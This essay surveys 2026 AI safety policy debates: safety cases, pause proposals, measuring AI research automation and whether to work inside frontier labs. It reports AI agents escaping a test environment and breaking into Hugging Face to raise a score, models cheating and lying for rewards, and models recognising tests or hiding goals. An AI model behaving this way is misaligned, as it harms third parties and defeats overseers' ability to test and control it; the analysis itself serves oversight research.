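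The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating. They would also check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a threshold at which this would block further progress. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training would not teach the model to disguise it. Developers would use versions of the model from the same run to attack the sandbox, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. If the person on call did not respond in time to a priority alert, the run would pause automatically.

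Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of how the company would reach a decision:

1. A team member other than the case's author writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds.
3. The case goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.
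4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The company would hold senior leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, give auditors enough access to check it, and publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

The dissent report is the best feature of this procedure, since people who write a safety case naturally look for reasons why a model is safe. The three vetoes are weaker than they look, because they all belong to senior managers of a company that loses ground to its rivals whenever a run stops. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He objects to relying on a list of known risks, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even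 if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it. He thinks carrying out all the listed measures would be a huge improvement on current practice, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI admits these requirements slow its releases. This is the company's own account of its process, and it doesn't show how good the cases are. Whether a company stops when its own case fails is a separate question.

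### Whether anyone could make one in time

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short. He uses the term for an argument that others can audit and that shows the risk to human survival is minimal. He was writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts, for which weak evidence of safety would be much more dangerous than it is for Opus 4.6. If such AI arrives within about four years, he thought there was a less than 20 per cent chance that a company would succeed in making the case before deploying it. He also thought companies were unlikely to pause without outside pressure.

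Greenblatt argues that the company would need security good enough to withstand the most capable states, which is more than the minimum in Hobbhahn's plan. He thinks no company is likely to achieve this within four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity. The company would also have to deal with scheming, and known methods are unlikely to provide enough evidence to rule it out. A scheming model that recognises tests would pass them, so passing is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. He also expects the alternatives, such as limiting what a scheming model could do, to fall short of high assurance.

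METR's reviews seem to support him. Even for a model that posed very little risk, METR could not rule out that the model could hide its goals, and it relied partly on experience after release. With a more dangerous model, such experience might come too late.

Greenblatt concludes that many people in AI safety act as though companies will produce these cases, and would work on other things if they expected companies not to. Other critics add that researchers spend far too much time on futures in which companies accept expensive and inconvenient precautions. On this view, someone with two years left should look for cheap measures that even a reluctant company would adopt.

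Supporters of safety cases reply that a failed attempt is still useful, because it shows decision-makers what nobody knows. METR's reviews are also good evidence for this, since they identified gaps that a less structured document could have hidden, including how the model's awareness of being tested affected the results and the lack of a convincing upper limit on its abilities. A board member can ask for the missing evidence before the next run, and a regulator can require it. Greenblatt accepts that less demanding cases could influence companies, but expects the effect to be fairly small, especially at the less responsible ones. He may well be right about a company that writes its own case, chooses its own reviewer and decides whether to publish. The effect should be larger where someone outside the company can demand the document and act on it.

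His argument is a strong reason not to plan on companies producing convincing safety cases for AGI, but a weaker objection to the rule that they shouldn't proceed without one. If he is right and companies followed the rule, development would stop once nobody could make a convincing case, so under short timelines, demanding a safety case may amount to demanding a pause.

### What people can prepare

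Outsiders can work on the evidence that existing safety cases lack. METR recommends tests that establish an upper limit on what a model can do, studies of how test awareness changes its behaviour, and training experiments that show how well it can learn to conceal its reasoning. Researchers can develop many of these methods on open models. People without technical training can take a published risk report, list the assumptions behind each claim, and record what would undermine the claim before the next model appears. Outside reviewers also need some independence from the companies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

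Employees, unlike outsiders, can draft a dissent report before anyone asks for one, get colleagues to agree in advance which test result would stop a run, and keep a list of the safety case's assumptions that names who is responsible for checking each one. Anyone who answers an internal survey about a model's abilities should record their reasons with the answer, so that they have to address those reasons if they later change their mind.

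Such work can carry personal risk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they argue that sudden dismissals and unclear rules make staff afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The letter gives only their side, but it is a good reason for employees to get the rules on outside contact in writing before they need them.

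Officials can decide which steps need a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, applies to models it has released and to some internal uses. A requirement to justify continued training would go further. Officials would also have to choose who assesses the cases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework that a frontier company proposed, points out that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five such companies. It considers liability for severe harm the hardest part to settle, because the other duties have little force without it and the proposed framework states it only as a principle.

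A law could also give assessors a right of access and let them publish without the company's consent, which would remove the veto that METR had to accept. Someone also needs to define what counts as passing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass it. Officials could commission drafts of both now, before a company has a finished model and a reason to argue for an easier test.

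## The view that more time is needed: a pause option or a pause now

If companies can't make a convincing safety case for AGI within two or three years, one answer is to give them more time. People who want this disagree about how to do it. Some would build the ability to pause and keep it ready. Others would slow development now, under rules that bind every leading company. The most worried would stop at once and resume only when developers can show they can control what they build. Critics often respond to the mildest proposal by attacking the most drastic one.

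None of these proposals would switch off existing chatbots. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the current ones as they do today.

### Building the means to pause

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support developing tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself. Fist and Khan defend roughly the same position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They work at the Institute for Progress, a policy organisation that generally welcomes new technology, and they see slower progress as a real loss because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They are also unsure how serious the risks of automated research are. But they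 want the government to take "low-regret" steps now (those with little downside if the risks prove overblown) so that it could slow development later if necessary.

An example with invented numbers shows why someone who opposes a pause today can still support preparing the option to pause. Suppose a pause that turns out to be necessary, and works, gains 100 overall, an unnecessary pause loses 30, and preparing the option loses 1. People who prepare and wait gain the 100 only if a pause becomes necessary and they manage to carry it out in time. People who pause now gain the 100 if a pause was necessary, but lose 30 if it wasn't.

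| Chance that a pause is necessary | Chance that a later pause works | Prepare and wait | Pause now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | +3 | −23.5 |
| 5% | 30% | +0.5 | −23.5 |
| 50% | 80% | +39 | +35 |
| 50% | 30% | +14 | +35 |

Preparing is worthwhile in every row. Pausing now is better only in the last row, for someone who thinks the danger is likely and a later pause would probably fail. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about pausing now if only one of them trusts governments and companies to stop in time.

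The result depends on preparation having only a small downside. Someone who fears what a government would do with the power to stop AI development might rate that downside at 5 instead of 1, and preparing would then lose in both of the first two rows. *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential sceptical essay from 2025, presents AI as a tool that will transform the economy over decades, and argues that if this is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. But the essay also treats reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal. Better measurement of how far AI has automated AI research would serve that goal, and it is one of the first things a pause option needs.

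### Slowing down under agreed conditions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for a slowdown. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The second is a July attack in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

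He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

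His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company admits them permanently, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
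3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's (2026) sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he is more specific about how the law should slow AI development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two of his mechanisms. The first is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to advance the next one. Safety work would be exempt. The second is a set of capability thresholds that a company could not pass without a matching improvement in safety. He proposes no values for these thresholds and would let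 the agency set them.

The waiting period limits how quickly AI models can be used to build better successors. If each new model must wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, even if building them takes no time. Anthropic already has a similar rule with a wait of only 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which would allow about 26 generations a year. A company could also get round the 90-day wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable", or by describing capability research as safety work.

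The case that Amodei's slowdown is enough depends on his belief that careful engineering can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence to set an example, encourages its rivals to race too. If alignment is as hard as Mowshowitz fears, an extra year or two may not be enough to solve it.

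The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, whereas its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as slowing development enough for the world to be ready when superintelligence arrives. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, discussed how the two countries could reach such an agreement.

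The project calls this the least bad plan it knows of, and thinks it plausible enough to aim for. The plan's best feature is that it works through the delay step by step, so critics can say which step they expect to fail. But a detailed story in which two governments cooperate isn't evidence that they will. The scenario also gives them until 2030, and someone who expects AGI in 2028 would need them to agree sooner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers tentative proposals for domestic regulation that a government could adopt without China.

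### The case for slowing down or stopping now

Paul Christiano thinks the danger is much closer. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces and transcribes three public lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, speaking only for himself. He sees a high risk that within three years AI systems will be in charge and even the most powerful people will be unable to stop them. He would put the chance at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He says that no quantitative model supports any such figure, and that it can only be a subjective opinion.

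His argument starts with the speed of AI progress, and he draws on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. Part of his evidence comes from mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and his concern that the same could happen in machine learning. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. Another reason to doubt that machine learning will move as quickly is that research agents failed to judge their own evidence in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment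 used older models.

Christiano then argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for a complete takeover.

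Christiano thinks developers should slow down before the danger is obvious because a late slowdown would be the hardest kind. By then a company might want to hold back a very powerful model but lack the security to keep others from stealing it. The people assessing the risk might also notice too late that things were going wrong. In terms of the table above, he thinks the danger is likely and a later pause would probably fail unless people first improved their ability to pause.

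Wiblin introduces him as thinking we should "probably slow down now" until security, governance and risk management are good enough to let us brake later, while Mowshowitz describes his recommendation as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Nobody can say in advance how long either would last, because that depends on when people finish the necessary work. This makes it harder to win support for than Amodei's 90 days, but a fixed period could end with the same problems unsolved.

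### How much time a pause gives

The faster AI is advancing, the more progress a pause of a given length holds back. If AI is now advancing twice as fast as it used to, a six-month pause holds back as much progress as used to take a year. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the figure is about eight to 18 months.

Researchers still get only six months in which to work. Suppose that a dangerous model is 12 months away and that making it safe takes what used to be 30 months of safety research. Researchers now work at 1.5 times their former speed, so without a pause they will have done 18 months' worth when the model arrives. With a six-month pause, the total depends on how companies use it:

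| Use of the six months | Safety work in the pause | Total when the model arrives | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies wait for it to end | 3 months' worth | 21 | No |
| Safety teams carry on as before | 9 months' worth | 27 | No |
| Companies move staff and computing power to safety, which doubles its pace | 18 months' worth | 36 | Yes |

A pause can fail even if everyone obeys it, so companies need to decide beforehand which researchers and how much computing power will move to safety work, and what those researchers will do first. Preparing AI to do safety research also makes a pause more useful, because researchers can keep using existing models while development of stronger ones stops.

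OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AI companies may have to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reports. Hospitals, banks and power companies could use the time to repair flaws in their software, even if alignment research made no progress.

### What a working pause needs

Anyone who orders a pause must first say what has to stop. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little about Christiano's main worry, because a company could still use its newest model internally to build the next. Stopping only the largest training runs would leave researchers free to find better algorithms,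 which they could apply as soon as the pause ended. Stopping that research as well would prevent that, but much of it consists of ordinary-looking experiments that outsiders would struggle to recognise.

Inspectors then need something to measure, and each of the obvious quantities has a serious weakness.

| Quantity to limit | What makes it useful | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in a training run | Inspectors can check chips and running times | Better algorithms get more from the same power |
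| Share of computing power that goes to AI research | It is close to the process that speeds up progress | A company can relabel its work, and outsiders need its records |
| Capability, or its rate of growth | It is closest to the danger | The results are uncertain and arrive late |

If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a limit on computing power left unchanged for two years will end up allowing models that would have needed eight times as much at the start. This is a good reason to prefer capability thresholds, as Amodei does. But companies discover a model's capabilities only after at least some of the training, and according to Rodriguez, testers found that about half the time OpenAI's Astra detected that it was being tested. Capability tests therefore share a weakness with the alignment tests behind safety cases. Limits on the rate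 of growth would also be hard to enforce, because with a margin as wide as 1.3 to 3, an inspector could not tell whether a company was obeying a rule that held progress to 1.5 times its former pace.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking many indicators together, because no single one measures automation perfectly. The indicators include how companies divide their computing power, the share of their research spending that goes to capital, how researchers spend their time, which permissions AI systems have, and how often those systems try to subvert the research. A rising capital share, for example, might mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that chips have become more expensive. If researchers are also spending less time on their own experiments while AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions, it becomes more likely that AI is replacing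 them.

Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies count their researchers and record how they use their computing power, which they can do easily, and that outside groups begin to estimate both from public sources. Where the figures are commercially sensitive, companies could report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would help in deciding when to consider a pause, but inspectors couldn't use them to identify a company that was breaking one.

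That kind of checking needs people with access. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators could track how the company uses its chips, read internal plans and ask staff whether a project has really stopped. Inspecting another country is much harder. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security company Gladstone AI, argues that no existing technology would let the United States verify confidently that China had stopped. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he and his brother Edouard tell Shapira that they want the enforcement tools ready before a crisis.

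Someone must also decide what starts the pause. The Harrises expect a disaster to trigger it, and Jeremie imagines a rogue AI cutting off electricity to 93 million people for a month and killing two million. Such a disaster would leave no doubt about the danger, but only after people had died, and Christiano fears that some accidents would leave nobody able to respond. Amodei's waiting period starts automatically with each much more capable model, so nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous. Thresholds could work the same way once an agency had set them.

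The order also needs a legal basis. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent companies from agreeing to pause. A government can solve this by ordering the pause or by explicitly permitting companies to coordinate.

The conditions for resuming are just as important, and people should settle them before the pause begins. Otherwise opponents will suspect that the pause is permanent, and it may end when a company runs short of money. One workable rule would let a developer resume once outside assessors accept its safety case for the next step and it has protected its existing model weights well enough. Assessors could approve a small increase in training first and check the results before allowing a larger one.

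Weight security should come before everything else on this list. As Mowshowitz explains in his discussion of the interview, if a company pauses because its model is dangerous and someone then steals the model, the company is in a close race with a less careful opponent and can no longer safely stop. A model that runs in commercial data centres all over the world may be impossible to protect against a determined state, but one that has never left the company might still be protected. Hobbhahn's plan also required strong security, for a different reason, so the work is useful whether or not there is a pause.

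### Objections and replies

President Trump refuses to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If AI brings decisive military and economic power, a country that stops while its rival continues may never recover. Amodei accepts much of this. He says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If China kept going at full speed, halving the American pace for a year would shorten that lead by six months, and the "extra year or two" he hopes for could eliminate it. American companies also worry about one another. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced a delay to its own next model.

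One reply is that a country gains nothing from winning the race if it can't control the AI it builds or if a rival steals it. Christiano expects both problems if companies race ahead with their current security. The American lead also depends on more than American speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, prevent model theft, and stop rivals from training their own models on the outputs of American ones without permission. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, slower American progress will slow them too.

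But these measures make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. A Chinese official would understandably object to a slowdown whose terms keep China behind. Jeremie Harris thinks a formal treaty is unrealistic because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects the two presidents to negotiate directly after a disaster. Plan A's ten-year delay would need China's consent, unlike a short pause within the existing lead.

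A second worry is that computing power will build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose that each year the number of chips doubles and better algorithms double what each chip can achieve, and that a one-year pause stops everything except chip manufacturing. On the first day after the pause, a company can train with twice as many chips as before. That is one of the two doublings the pause was supposed to delay, so the real delay is six months, not 12. The new model would also be a bigger step beyond the old one than usual, which would make its behaviour harder to predict from earlier tests.

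Regulators could prevent the jump by limiting the first training runs after a pause and raising the limit gradually. Companies can meanwhile use the extra chips to run existing models for customers and safety researchers. A government could go further and restrict chip production, but any hidden stock would then give its owner a larger advantage, since everyone else would have fewer chips. Stricter limits on chips therefore require better inspection.

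Delay also means more deaths if advanced AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses the case made by critics, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. It also discusses how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Supporters of a slowdown answer that people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and that progress would still seem fast.

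The benefits lost to a pause can be roughly compared with the takeover risk it would reduce. If advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, an 18-month delay would lose 3 per cent of them, while a takeover at the start would lose them all. On those assumptions, a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than three percentage points. Christiano would consider that a modest target, but a pause could not meet it for anyone who puts the total risk below 3 per cent. The calculation treats everyone's benefits as interchangeable, though, and someone who would die during those 18 months has good reason to reject it.

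Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects to the power that such controls would give officials. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. This is a serious objection, especially since the company behind the proposal is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei responds that the law should apply only to frontier companies, let states set stricter rules, and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. But none of this would stop an official from using a pause to punish a political opponent, so a law should also state the grounds for a pause, limit how long it can last without renewal, and let courts review it.

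Unrestricted development concentrates power too. Shapira reports in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that Stephen Casper, a researcher who supports a pause, is relatively unworried about extinction but fears that a few companies will hold extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled. Chan and colleagues warn that automating research could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them. A pause under public rules might therefore spread power more widely than a race would, provided the regulator is more accountable than the companies.

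Some people who want more time still worry about asking for it too soon. If they demand a pause and nothing terrible happens, fewer people may listen the next time. The 2023 campaign is the obvious example, and the question of whether it was a mistake still came up in late 2026, in an interview with the AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (Shapira, 2026, *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). Christiano's forecast could be misunderstood in the same way. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, so there is a two-in-three chance that it won't arrive by then, and many people would then conclude that he had been wrong.

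If campaigners wait until everybody agrees, a pause may no longer work. They can protect their credibility by saying what evidence they would accept for and against a pause. For example, they could ask for a pause if AI systems take over a stated share of research before companies can secure their model weights, and say in advance which results would make them withdraw the request. People who ask only for the ability to pause risk less, because they can be right to want it even if nobody ever needs to use it.

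## The view that influence depends on where one works

Relatively few people decide whether a company halts a training run, rejects a weak safety case or gives its AI researchers sensible work, and most of them are employees. Many people with short timelines therefore try to get jobs at these companies. Others think that safety-minded staff mostly help a company race, and would rather put pressure on it from outside. Since September 2026, a few people have also been able to inspect a company from within while working for someone else.

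### The case for joining

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a January 2025 post by someone about to join a company's safety team, collects arguments on both sides. Safety research matters only if it influences an important AI system. An outsider has to hope that the people who build the system will read the research, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and use it, whereas an employee has a manager whose job includes persuading those people. Employees can also study unreleased models, run much larger experiments and see how the company really makes decisions.

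It takes time for ideas to spread into a company and for newcomers to earn trust. Someone who joins a month before AI agents take over most of the research will know few of the people in charge and have no record of giving good advice. Jurkovic expected outside researchers to become largely irrelevant at that point, because national security rules would widen the gap between public and private knowledge. Safety staff inside the company would still oversee the AI agents doing the research.

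The first three rows below apply Jurkovic's rule (importance times the chance of use) to two researchers, using invented numbers. The last two rows account for what would have happened without those researchers.

| | Inside researcher | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | 4 | 10 |
| Chance that the company uses it | 50% | 10% |
| Value by Jurkovic's rule | 2 | 1 |
| What a replacement would have achieved | 1.6 | 0 |
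| Difference the researcher makes | 0.4 | 1 |

By the rule alone, the insider does twice as much good. The outsider could match this by raising the chance of use to 20 per cent, perhaps by asking a company's safety team what it lacks or making the method cheaper to run. But far more people want jobs on these teams than the companies can hire. If the next candidate would have been nearly as good, the insider adds little, while the outsider may be doing something nobody else would have tried. The insider again does more good at a company that would otherwise have hired someone with no interest in safety. If that person would have achieved only 0.2, the insider adds 1.8.

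The rule also undervalues work that can be useful without a company adopting it. In May 2026, METR announced that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, a finding that an employee would have struggled to publish. New ideas also often start outside the companies. Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, pioneered AI control, and the companies adopted it once it looked promising.

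### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood imagines a company in a great hurry whose leaders claim to care about AI risk but don't take scheming seriously. Ten employees do take it seriously, and they can collect concrete evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, install safeguards, and try to align a model well enough to trust it with further work. They have very little political capital, so they keep their jobs only as long as tolerating them is easier for the company than firing them. Their safeguards have to use few resources, and colleagues will get rid of anything that slows their own work. Shlegeris therefore favours control methods that one team can run without much help from the others.

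He sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Commenters thought this was far too much. Ten people out of 1,000 researchers might expect 1 per cent, and one critic guessed 0.3 per cent, because the company would consider their work less useful than everyone else's. The critic thought they could still do something useful with that. His main objection was that almost every worthwhile safeguard interferes with other people's work, since even asking a colleague for information takes up the colleague's time. He made a partial exception for checking records of what AI agents had done inside the company, which would disrupt little and might produce analysis the company wanted anyway.

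Other commenters pointed out that the company might keep its teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important project to a small trusted group. The last seems the most serious under short timelines, because leaders need to involve fewer employees as AI does more of the research.

Ten people with ordinary skills would probably change very little, and supporters of the idea accept that some of them would need unusual drive and political sense. Shlegeris claims that ten is still much better than none, especially if outsiders supply them with methods that work on a tiny budget. He suggests that if the careless company has a clear lead, more responsible rivals should perhaps focus on safety research the leader can adopt.

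### What joining can cost

The most obvious drawback is that the employee may help to bring about the danger. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that every frontier company is trying to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, and that research rarely survives there unless it serves this goal. Even safety work can serve it. A company can use a test for dangerous capabilities as a target for improving its product, and a better understanding of a model's internals can lead to more efficient training. A common defence is that a careful company should be powerful, since it would handle AGI better and lobby for better laws. This can't be true of every company, though it may be true of one, and employees at each have an incentive to believe it of their own.

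Employees may also have to keep quiet. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Informal pressure is harder to remove. Someone who admires a group that campaigns for a pause may hesitate to say so in front of colleagues whose work the pause would stop. Before publishing a post about his move from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith showed it to the communications staff of both organisations, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. Readers cannot tell whether this changed what he published.

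Staff who own equity in a company also get richer if it succeeds, and their shares often vest (become theirs to keep) only after they have stayed for a set time. They can rarely sell shares in a private company, so their savings continue to depend on it, sometimes long after they leave. According to the post on reasons for and against joining, this financial stake is most worrying in people who decide whether to release a model, and people's opinions also tend to drift towards the median of those around them, often without their noticing. The drift could be an improvement, because insiders know things that outsiders don't. But employees whose fears fade just as their shares become valuable have good reason to be suspicious of the change.

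The careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated its advice on working at frontier AI companies in May 2024, after a year of events that had made it more concerned about these jobs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) still concludes that joining can be good or bad, depending on the role, the company and the person.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also thought they cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he called on other staff to rethink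 their work.

Coxon's interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is more measured. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to skip steps in its oversight. He said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became excessive and helped people justify pushing on. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor and now routinely recognised tests. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares, but his short stay limits what he could have observed.

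Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, and Coxon's announcement prompted him to explain his decision sooner than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he agrees with Coxon about the danger but is mainly concerned with what the public can't see. He thinks a company could go through an explosive acceleration in AI research, or lose control of its systems, without anyone outside finding out. As long as that is true, he doubts that politicians will find the will to restrain the companies, though he is optimistic that people can build the technical means. He decided to join METR, and he wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, report accidents and near-misses, and let independent assessors check them against minimum standards.

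Neither man's argument depends on Anthropic being worse than its rivals. Benton says many of his former colleagues are also terrified but feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. People who agree about the risk can therefore still disagree about whether to stay. Benton's case for leaving is easier to generalise from, because he named a problem he could work on better elsewhere. Coxon's drew far more attention, with over 115 million views of his post within a day or so. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving versions of the same warning for years.

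### What pressure from inside has achieved

OpenAI's employees showed their power in 2023, when their support brought Sam Altman back after the board had removed him. They were defending their chief executive, however, and staff who wanted more caution have had less success. In spring 2024 many safety employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders to give safety enough priority. One of them, Jan Leike, said the company had broken its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the promise that summer and said the company had, in May, removed the clauses that let it take back stock options and required staff to keep silent. Removing the clauses gave staff more freedom to speak, but it required much less of the company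 than devoting a fifth of its computing power to safety would have.

The largest joint effort so far is "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 2026 that asked for tools to slow automated AI research. Its signatories warned that automated research might push AI capabilities beyond what anyone can understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools.

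Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early total of 1,224 signatures and a breakdown from the evening of 28 July, based on LinkedIn workforce numbers.

| Company | Signatures | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed the letter at a much higher rate. The signatories included Amodei and several co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientist and the chief research officer at OpenAI, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Meta's chief scientist. Elon Musk's xAI was not represented. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its research, published in June, had pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

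Mowshowitz attributes this support partly to careful drafting. People could sign the letter without agreeing that a slowdown was necessary yet, or that AI might kill everyone. The wording also allowed the companies to endorse it without changing anything they did.

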